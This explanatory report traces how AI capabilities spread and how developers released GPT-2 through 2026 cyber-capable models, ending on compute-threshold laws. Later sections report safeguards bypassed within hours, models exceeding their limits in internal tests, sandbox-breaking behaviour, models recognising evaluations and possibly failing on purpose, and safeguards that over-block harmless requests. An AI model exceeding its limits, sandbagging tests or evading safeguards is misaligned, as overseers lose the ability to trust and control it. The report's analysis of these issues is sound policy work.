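GPT-3 was harder to reproduce. OpenAI described it in May 2020, and Meta announced the first working deliberate copy, OPT-175B, 23 months later. Cottier's case studies in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022) compare the resources used to build the two models. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

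| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

On these estimates, the whole project cost about four times as much as the final run, so Howard's doubling would have underestimated the cost of a model this size. Newer GPUs explain much of the fall in price from GPT-3 to OPT-175B.

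*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), Meta's account of training a model like GPT-3, shows why money wasn't enough. The team followed GPT-3's design and most of its settings, and trained the model on 992 GPUs. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. When the loss shot up, the engineers returned to an earlier saved copy, lowered the learning rate and tried again. They also tried a simpler optimiser, but switched back when progress stalled.

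OPT-175B performed similarly to GPT-3. On 16 tests without examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three, while both model families gave erratic results on the other three. Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for the largest. By July 2022, everyone had access to BLOOM, a model of similar size from the BigScience collaboration that resembled GPT-3 but was not an exact copy.

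Rethink Priorities names compute as the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by engineering skill. A team needed at least two years of combined experience training models with billions of parameters. Data and algorithms were much less of a problem, because OpenAI had published most of the method and collecting the raw text cost only about $660,000. EleutherAI, an independent research group, tried to copy GPT-3 but reached only 20 billion parameters.

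Money and skill could partly replace each other. With about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven laboratories could have reproduced GPT-3 in 2022. With $10 million, a team could have made more mistakes and still succeeded, so about four people with two years of combined experience would have been enough.

Rich competitors took much less time than the 23 months. DeepMind had Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but delayed publishing it. DeepMind and Google already had the computers and engineers, but they had been slower than OpenAI to see how useful a model like GPT-3 would be and how predictably larger models improved. Cottier therefore ranks publicity about GPT-3 as what sped up the others most.

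This fits Howard's view that showing something is possible gives away much of the secret. But withholding publication might not have protected the idea for long. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have discovered the equivalent of one or the other in about six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

Running a copied model is much cheaper than creating it. Anyone with BLOOM's parameters could generate 150 million English words in a day for about $240 of computing. Even the largest deployment that Cottier considered viable would use about a fifth as much compute as developing the model. Publishing the parameters therefore removes most of the cost of misusing a model.

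### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, offer a simple model of how an ability spreads. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h represents the price of hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a represents the efficiency of the algorithms. Together,

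p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As hardware and algorithms improve, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). The same budget also buys better performance (the performance effect). If a dangerous ability appears above a certain level of performance, the biggest spender reaches that level first, then a company with a moderate budget, and eventually an individual. By the time the others get there, the biggest spender has reached a higher level.

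If the cost of a given model falls by a factor g each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

t = ln(C₀/C₁) / ln g years.

For a training run that costs $100 million today, the price would drop to $1 million after:

| Yearly fall in cost | Time to reach $1 million |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, as for GPT-2 | 5.0 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |

The rate of 3 is Ho and colleagues' estimate for pretraining, and the rate of 10 is Epoch AI's best guess for all training. By the time the price falls to $1 million, a leading developer that still spends $100 million gets a model that would have cost $10 billion at the start. This assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate at every budget. If efficiency gains grow with compute, as they did for the transformer, small developers may have to wait longer.

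The rates of 3 and 10 also leave out cheaper hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the performance per dollar of GPUs used for machine learning doubled about every two years, or grew 1.4-fold a year. Combined with a threefold gain from algorithms each year, this shortens the wait from 4.2 years to 3.2. The fall in GPT-2's price already includes hardware. If hardware improved at the rate Pilz and colleagues cite, it would account for an 11-fold saving over the seven years, leaving a factor of about 53 for software, algorithms and data, or 1.8 a year. That is close to the 1.57 that Patel and Han measured for small models.

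The framework first assumes that each developer's spending stays constant and that all developers have the same algorithms, then relaxes both assumptions. The leaders have raised their spending quickly. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million by the framework's estimate, which is lower than Cottier's, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. The leaders also increasingly keep their algorithms secret, and both changes widen their lead.

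The gap between the leading developers and others narrows when performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had little room to improve and others could catch up. If a dangerous ability has such a ceiling, everyone's models eventually reach about the same level.

Pilz and colleagues think governments and developers should use the time before an ability spreads to build defences. The leading developer's newer model could find flaws in software before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well where attack is easier than defence. For example, a better protein model might still not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a slightly worse one.

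### How far behind open-weight models are

Several large developers now publish the parameters of capable models, so the gap between the best of these and the best closed models can be used to track how quickly others catch up. Epoch AI put the gap at about 4 months in May 2026. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put it at 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek said its V4 model was 3 to 6 months behind the leaders. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the gap between American and Chinese models at 6 to 12 months.

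These figures overlap but measure different things. Amodei compares countries, but a Chinese model may be closed, and an open-weight model may come from elsewhere. The British figure covers one group of abilities, while general benchmarks cover many and include familiar tests that developers can train for directly. A model can be close behind on school mathematics but much further behind at breaking into a network.

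Both companies also have an interest in the answer. DeepSeek benefits from appearing close to the leaders. Amodei was explaining why Anthropic could postpone a training run by six weeks, a delay that is easier to justify if Chinese developers are further behind.

Any estimate of the lag in months is also sensitive to small differences in scores. The record on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 14 points in the year to March 2026. At that pace, a 4-month lag is less than 5 points, and an error of one point in a model's score changes the estimated lag by almost a month. Nobody knows how long an open-weight model will take to match the newest abilities until one does, so an average over past catch-ups could understate the lag just after a jump.

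Other developers now match a frontier model's scores within a few months, whereas reproducing GPT-3 took 23 months, even though frontier models now cost far more to train. This is partly because matching a model's scores is easier than reproducing the model, but the number of rich developers who are trying has probably mattered more. Many companies now see a reason to spend millions of dollars on a language model, which few did in 2020.

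Competitors with closed models can be faster still. Soon after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Transformer described as similarly capable of carrying out a cyberattack, or perhaps slightly worse. OpenAI was presumably working on such a model before Anthropic's announcement, since it could hardly have trained one in the time between. No decision by Anthropic about its own model could have prevented that work.

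### Copying a model through its answers

Some developers may be catching up through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's developer may have spent a great deal on finding out how to get good answers to those questions, while the copier pays only for the queries to obtain them.

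Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, accused China of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American models. He said the government had evidence and would consider ways to hold foreign organisations accountable. The accusation doesn't show how much these campaigns contributed to any Chinese model. If they contributed a lot, the short lag depends partly on leading developers continuing to sell access to their models.

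Nobody can distil a model without seeing its output, so how easily others can copy it depends partly on what the developer withholds. OpenAI kept GPT-3's parameters private but let customers use the model through its servers, which gave them answers they could train on. A developer that limits access to a few vetted organisations exposes much less output, and one that uses a model only internally exposes almost none. Withholding a model completely therefore slows imitators more than withholding only its parameters, though it doesn't slow a rival that can develop the same ability independently.

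A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the full model without distillation or training, and pays only to run it. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithms. A rival who stole the algorithms could use them to train later models more cheaply, even after any stolen parameters had become outdated.

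## Release decisions from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Other developers usually catch up, so withholding a model mostly delays access to its capabilities. Since 2019, developers have created this delay in several ways, from publishing a smaller version first to selling the full model with some functions blocked. The evidence behind these decisions has also changed a great deal.

### GPT-2's four stages

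In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions. Studies of how convincing the larger versions were came later. OpenAI said in its announcement, quoted by Howard, that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), OpenAI did not adopt the plan of publishing progressively larger versions until May.

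| 2019 | Version published | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample output from all four versions, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First report on the release, a model contract for sharing |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, the updated report |

(The smallest version is the one OpenAI had first listed at 117 million parameters.)

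*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI expected larger versions of GPT-2 to be more useful, including for misuse, because they wrote coherent text more reliably. OpenAI published the versions from smallest to largest so that it could study how people used each one before releasing the next. Meanwhile, four research institutions worked with the larger versions, either under contract or through a secure interface.

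One of them, Cornell University, tested how believable GPT-2's news articles were. When researchers picked out the most readable samples, readers found those from the 355-million version credible about 66% of the time. Samples from the two largest versions reached about 75%, similar to real *New York Times* articles. The researchers then automated the selection, which is closer to how a spammer would work, and asked people for a credibility score out of 10. OpenAI reported these averages:

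| Version | Credibility score | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | 0.19 |

Each step roughly doubles the model's size, but the second gained less than a third as much as the first. OpenAI cited this small gain as a reason to publish the largest version. The argument is reasonable, since anyone who wanted to generate fake news already had the 774-million-parameter version. But if a developer compares each version only with the last one it published, a series of small steps can add up to a large one.

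The Cornell results also weakened the assumption that larger models are more dangerous. The versions differed more in accuracy than in clarity or believability, but accuracy mattered less to readers, who often explained away mistakes they had noticed.

Detecting GPT-2's text was harder than producing it. OpenAI's best detector identified about 95% of the largest version's output. If a website receives 10,000 articles, 100 of them machine-written, a detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds will catch 95 of the 100. It will also flag 495 articles written by people, so about five in six flagged articles will be false positives. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%.

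OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but the discussion had died down by mid-May and the people involved seemed to know little about the technology. They found no sign of large-scale misuse. The search could find only people who talk in public, so it couldn't rule out misuse by governments or well-funded criminals, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Another partner, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, showed that misuse was at least possible. It fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and got propaganda consistent with each ideology.

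By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could build the model themselves. Before the announcement, OpenAI hadn't known whether other laboratories would develop something similar, or how quickly. It later struggled to find out how far others had got in copying GPT-2, so it couldn't tell how much time the delay was gaining. By November larger models were public, and OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the community a complete test case. By then the delay was more useful as practice for releasing future models than as protection against GPT-2.

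### The dispute over withholding GPT-2

Howard compared OpenAI's decision to the way security researchers handle software flaws. They are expected to help others prepare before publishing the details, so that attackers can't exploit a "zero-day" flaw that nobody has had time to fix. Specialists had warned about language models for years, but he thought people rarely take such a threat seriously until they see it demonstrated. OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld it, which gave people a demonstration and a few months to respond.

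Howard argued just as strongly for releasing GPT-2. Withholding it would hardly slow a hostile government, but would keep it from many people who might build defences. He believed that large communities are better at creating than destroying, and gave Wikipedia and open-source software as examples. People who can't try a model also have to rely on others' descriptions of what it can do, which makes public debate less informed. He didn't know which choice was right.

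Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown students who published a copy of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying. He thought large language models were the best tools for detecting text they had generated.

OpenAI's experiments only partly support him. Its best detector was based on RoBERTa, a language model that isn't designed to generate text, and beat a detector of equivalent capacity based on GPT-2. Building it required examples of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI had published for all four versions in May. Defenders could therefore do useful work without the withheld parameters. But detectors did worse on text from fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, and researchers need the parameters to make and study such copies.

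Some researchers dismissed GPT-2's staged release as a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but doubted it needed so much fanfare. His institute had helped develop Grover and also released it in stages. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought GPT-2 was too easy to replicate for a staged release to help much, but valued the precedent.

A sincere warning and a publicity stunt can look the same on the day of an announcement. OpenAI's later conduct fits a sincere warning better, since it spent nine months on studies and then released GPT-2 for free. However, Solaiman and colleagues thought media attention had prompted the talk of misuse on the forums they were watching.

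Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as practice. He argued that developers of far more powerful systems would need past cases to learn from, and somebody had to create the first ones. Five years later, when he was at Anthropic, he was more critical of predictions of AI risks. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his view that people who make them have a poor record on when harms will come, how widespread they will be and how severe. Clark considered this a serious problem when people use predictions to justify policy now. He also warned that governments rarely give up powers, but he still wanted them to monitor what AI systems can do and how the systems spread.

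### GPT-3 and access through an API

For GPT-3, OpenAI instead kept the parameters private and opened an API in June 2020. The API let a customer's program send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and get the continuation back. Customers had to join a waiting list until OpenAI dropped it in November 2021.

Each stage of GPT-2's release was final because OpenAI could not recall the weights it had published. An API lets the developer watch for misuse, cut off a customer, change the model or withdraw it. For a model on the developer's servers, "staged release" now usually means admitting more users or adding functions step by step, and the developer can reverse any of those steps.

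An API also makes misuse easier by reducing the skill needed to use a model. In 2019 it took some programming skill to get useful text out of GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues expected someone to build a public interface for producing text in bulk, and warned that unskilled people could then misuse the technology. Whether an API is safer than published parameters therefore depends partly on how well the developer supervises its use.

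How a model is released also depends on security. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the parameters, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted version opened.

### Open weights and marginal risk

Publishing a model's parameters has benefits that an API can't fully match. Anyone can examine the model, adapt it and run it on private data, and no company can later withdraw it or raise its price. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) gives the example of languages with too little written text to train a model from scratch. Their speakers may still be able to adapt an open model trained on many languages.

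Publishing a model's parameters gives permanent access to honest and malicious users alike. If the model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can't monitor its use, block requests or recall it. A developer that starts with an API can still publish the parameters later, which favours waiting when nobody yet knows what the model can do. However, waiting keeps the parameters from researchers and small organisations that could have used them in the meantime.

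In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue for assessing marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. They recommend identifying a specific threat, then asking how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences cope. Evaluators need these answers to judge how much worse the model makes the threat and whether defenders could adapt. They found that most studies of misuse skipped part of this comparison.

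A model that writes fluent phishing emails adds little risk if criminals already have plenty of good emails and struggle mainly to get them past spam filters. OpenAI's comparison of 6.91 with 6.72 was an early, informal use of this reasoning. The reasoning is limited because the baseline rises whenever somebody releases another model, so ten developers could each truthfully claim to add very little while together making an attack much easier.

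Marginal risk is largest just after a capability jump, when no available tool can do what the new model does. By this measure, the largest version of GPT-2 posed little marginal risk by November 2019, and Claude Mythos Preview posed much more in April 2026.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, gives the reason. In testing, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anyone with access could use it to attack software as well as repair it.

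Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* reports roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and JPMorgan Chase.

Anthropic had also been cautious about using the model internally. Early signs during training suggested that it would be very capable, so for the first time staff spent 24 hours checking its behaviour before making an early version widely available to colleagues on 24 February. The company chose to withhold the model from the public although its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, didn't require this. Anthropic judged the catastrophic risks covered by the policy to be low.

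Howard's comparison with software flaws applies almost literally here. Glasswing gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. His worry about excluding defenders applies less here than it did to GPT-2, because a company that repairs a browser protects everyone who installs the update. But the other organisations still have to wait for the repairs. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, a reprinted *Wall Street Journal* report, notes that some in the industry were alarmed by the number of flaws. Someone must write, test and install a repair for each one.

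Anthropic alone chose who received this advantage. Big Technology asked who gains when the most capable models go to companies that already dominate the industry. In 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. The board would also protect outside testers, who might otherwise soften their criticism for fear of losing access.

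### Suspicions about Anthropic's motives

As with GPT-2, some people suspected the announcement was marketing. Transformer quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comparing it to saying "We have built a bomb" and then selling bomb shelters. His company is a direct competitor, so he had his own reasons to play down the danger.

Tests of GPT-5.5 make it unlikely that Anthropic's warning about Mythos was purely marketing, though it could still have been good for business. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. Mythos was about as capable, according to Transformer's comparison, so models with roughly the abilities Anthropic described existed.

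Others, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House, suggested that Anthropic lacked the computers to serve a large model to everyone, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report. Later events don't settle the question. Mowshowitz's *AI #167*, written in May, reports that Anthropic had just leased a large data centre from SpaceX, which immediately let it raise customers' usage limits. A month later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. We would expect this order of events if Anthropic had lacked computers, if it had needed those two months to build safeguards, or if both were true.

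*White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos, despite the restrictions, on the day Anthropic announced it. Limiting access to about 50 organisations reduces the number of people who can misuse a model, but each organisation is also another place where security can fail.

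### The White House's objection

In late April, Anthropic proposed admitting about 70 more organisations, which would have brought the total to about 120. The White House objected, citing security. Some officials also feared that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own work with Mythos. This second concern is about who gets priority access, not how dangerous the model is.

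Mowshowitz called this the start of an era of "prior restraint", in which the government sees a model early and can veto its release. He thought the veto was probably illegal but doubted that this would stop the government. Glasswing soon expanded anyway, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists an extension to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries.

### GPT-5.5 and general release with safeguards

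OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to the public instead of to a list of partners. It trained the model to refuse dangerous hacking requests and used a programme called Trusted Access to allow more of them only for users it had vetted.

With this approach, a developer doesn't have to pick 50 recipients for its model. Ordinary users get the model's help with everything else, and a small security firm can apply for more access. But the approach works only as long as the safeguards hold. AISI's experts took six hours to find a general way around the ones they tested. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI couldn't properly check the final version.

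The two companies had models of similar ability but made opposite decisions. The difference came from how much each was willing to rely on safeguards, not from their tests of what the models could do. The public had only OpenAI's word that its safeguards were good enough. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, concluded that no developer should make this decision alone.

### One model in two forms

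In June, Anthropic moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to everyone, but an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests that touched on risky subjects. Mythos 5 had some of these safeguards removed and went to a small group of Glasswing partners.

Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously and admitted they would sometimes catch harmless requests. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so Anthropic withheld a small share of the model's answers from most customers. It could also adjust that share later, which GPT-2's staged release didn't allow.

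Within days, the government intervened again. *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI* (Day, 2026) reported on 13 June that Anthropic would disable both models for all customers, including those using the safeguarded version. Two days later, *Anthropic meet White House officials to dispute ban* (Sunil, 2026) described talks between Anthropic and officials about security and exports. By the end of the month, the White House was also seeking limits on OpenAI's latest models, and *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported growing criticism of the restrictions.

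The government then approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and agencies. Park (2026), in *Trump Admin Clears Anthropic's Mythos AI for 100+ US Orgs*, adds that their foreign employees could use it too. Park relies on other outlets for this, but Anthropic confirms on its website that it restored access for a set of American organisations after government approval. The interruption also shows that a government can have a model switched off when it runs on a company's servers, unlike a model whose parameters have been published.

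### GPT-6 Astra and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI rates its models against a set of risk levels called the Preparedness Framework. GPT-6 Astra was the first to reach the highest level, Critical, for cybersecurity. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) notes that OpenAI paused the model about a month before its September release because it had triggered safety protocols.

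OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating for cyber capability, but the rating determined who could use the model and which functions they could use. ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the released version to defensive security work and planned to open the more advanced functions gradually through Daybreak, a programme for defenders.

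OpenAI treated the next version more strictly. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. OpenAI's list of releases shows two other GPT-6.1 models, Sol on 29 September and Terra on 26 October, but not GPT-6.1 Astra.

In this case the worry was what the model might do without being asked, while with GPT-2 and Mythos Preview it was that people might misuse them. Vetting customers doesn't help much against a model that oversteps its instructions, since it could do so even when the customer is honest. That may be why OpenAI held back the whole model this time instead of blocking some of its functions.

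### The November 2026 releases

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models, none with open weights, that Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI released between 9 and 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had restricted cyber functions most visibly, moved in opposite directions.

Anthropic relaxed its limits with Fable 5.2, which blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the requests it stopped blocking were harmless.

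Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations can apply for the unrestricted version through expanded programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. That version found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws in Anthropic's test, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards. But Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) points to a footnote in which Anthropic rates that version and Opus 5.5 as roughly equal on its other cyber tests. So Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for everyday work, has nearly the same cyber abilities as the company's most restricted model, and only the safeguards keep most customers from using them.

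OpenAI tightened its limits when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In an internal test, the models tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) gives the share of attempts in which they managed to run code of their choice, along with prices that allow a rough comparison:

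| Model | Successful attempts | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.5% | $50 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 53.5% | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 50.5% | $10 |

Neither new model could break into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI nevertheless restricted more requests by default. It acknowledged that this would hinder some legitimate research and make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. It was also cautious because the new models had at first been worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around their rules.

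About two weeks after the release, AISI published results for GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. AISI tested the model on a simulated company network that specialists had spent five months building, and had expected the network to resist AI models for at least a few months. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, citing *The Guardian*, reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts, at an average cost of about $168. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded every time but took much longer.

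These results are for the underlying model, not the version on sale. The network was also smaller than a real company's and had no security staff watching for intruders. Still, anyone who could reliably get past the safeguards on the version on sale could attempt such an attack for less than the price of a cheap laptop.

### From size to tests of ability

| Model | What the developer held back | Main evidence or reason | Time until wider access |
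|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | The three larger versions | Better text from larger models | 9 months for the largest |
| GPT-3 | The parameters | A release can't be undone | 17 months until anyone could sign up |
| Mythos Preview | The whole model, except for partners | It exploited unknown flaws | 9 weeks until Fable 5, with safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 | Risky cyber help | Cyber tests | Public at once, with safeguards |
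| GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cyber functions | Critical rating | Gradual, through Daybreak |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | It exceeded its limits in tests | Not on OpenAI's list by early November |

Only GPT-2's release schedule directly followed model size. OpenAI used parameter count as a proxy for danger because it had little other evidence, and its partners' studies then showed how imperfect the proxy was. Size also affected GPT-3's release. Few customers had the hardware to run a model with 175 billion parameters, so an API was the practical choice anyway.

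Scale may well have given Mythos Preview its abilities, but Anthropic withheld it because of what it did in tests. A smaller model with the same results would have raised the same problem. GPT-6.2 Sol comes close to this case. It costs a fifth as much as GPT-6 Astra and is presumably smaller, yet it succeeded far more often than Astra on the browser test. A policy of withholding only the largest models would have allowed Sol's release. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity.

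Release decisions still involve guesswork, even with tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is organised around the thresholds in the company's framework, but someone still has to decide when a set of results crosses one. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic gathers plenty of data and then decides by "vibes". He thinks most of these decisions are right, but he wants Anthropic to say in advance what result would cross its next threshold for biological risk.

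He also disputes Anthropic's finding that its models do not speed up AI research enough to cross another threshold. METR, an independent testing organisation, had just estimated that AI was making such research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about its own model. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

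Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Both Anthropic and OpenAI reported more signs of this in their November models than in earlier ones. This is less of a problem for tests of ability, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whatever it believed about the situation. A model could still hide an ability by failing on purpose. The problem is greater for decisions like the one about GPT-6.1 Astra, where the developer wants to know whether a model will respect its limits, because a model that does so when it suspects a test may not do so in real use.

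## Rules and proposals triggered by compute or loss

Lawmakers who expect larger models to bring abilities that nobody can name in advance have chosen to require a closer look at every model above a certain amount of training compute. They have no finished model to test and don't know what to test for, but training compute tends to rise with ability, and developers know it before training starts.

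A compute threshold makes sense only if new abilities tend to come with scale. If they do, the threshold can identify the models most likely to surprise their developers, even when nobody can predict which abilities will appear.

### The thresholds in three laws

In 2023, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but two state laws use the same threshold. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

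| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the European Commission, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025, and the Commission can impose fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | A public report with each new model, incident reports, and a published safety framework from large developers | In force since January 2026 |
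| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report a serious incident | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

EU law presumes that a model that crosses the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", but the developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has such capabilities. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that they will, so the notice can be due before training ends.

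California counts the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of their risk assessments for models they use internally.

None of these laws requires a developer to ask permission before training a model. The Commission can have a dangerous model withdrawn from the European market. California can fine a developer that fails to report or breaks its own published framework, but it can't stop a release.

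To see how the thresholds apply, suppose a developer plans to train a model with 800 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. The approximation of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives

6 × (8 × 10^11) × (1.8 × 10^13) ≈ 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is more than eight times the EU threshold but below the state laws' threshold. If reinforcement learning then adds 20% more compute, the total reaches 1.04 × 10^26, which exceeds the state threshold too.

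The formula is an approximation, and the laws count actual operations. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula should include only the parameters used for each token. For a model with recurrent depth, it underestimates the compute.

An auditor can check the result against the hardware. An H100 GPU performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, pretraining this model would take about 28,000 GPUs running for 90 days. At $3 per GPU-hour, the price used for the nanochat runs, that would cost about $180 million.

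### Compute as a first filter

Few developers can spend that much, which is one of the main attractions of a compute threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended the idea in autumn 2024, soon after California's governor vetoed an earlier bill and questioned whether rules should depend on the cost and compute of training. It argues that compute should determine which models developers have to test for dangerous abilities, and that the test results should determine whether a model needs any restrictions.

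Rules triggered by a model's number of users or its effect on society may apply too late, because nobody knows either until after release. Testing every new model would mean thousands of evaluations of models that almost certainly pose no danger, at a cost that large companies could bear more easily than startups. With a threshold, a regulator can test the first few models above it and raise the threshold if they prove harmless.

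Transformer defends thresholds only for dangers that existing models don't yet pose, such as substantial help with biological weapons. It describes thresholds as poorly suited to problems like racial bias, which small models can also have.

The argument depends on the most capable language models also being the ones trained with the most compute. That was a reasonable claim when Transformer made it in 2024, but the relationship has since weakened. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the compute, so a compute threshold set between the two would have covered Grok 4 but not GPT-5.

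### Objections to compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, had already warned in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Newer small models often outperform older ones many times their size. Her examples include the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, which did better than the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM.

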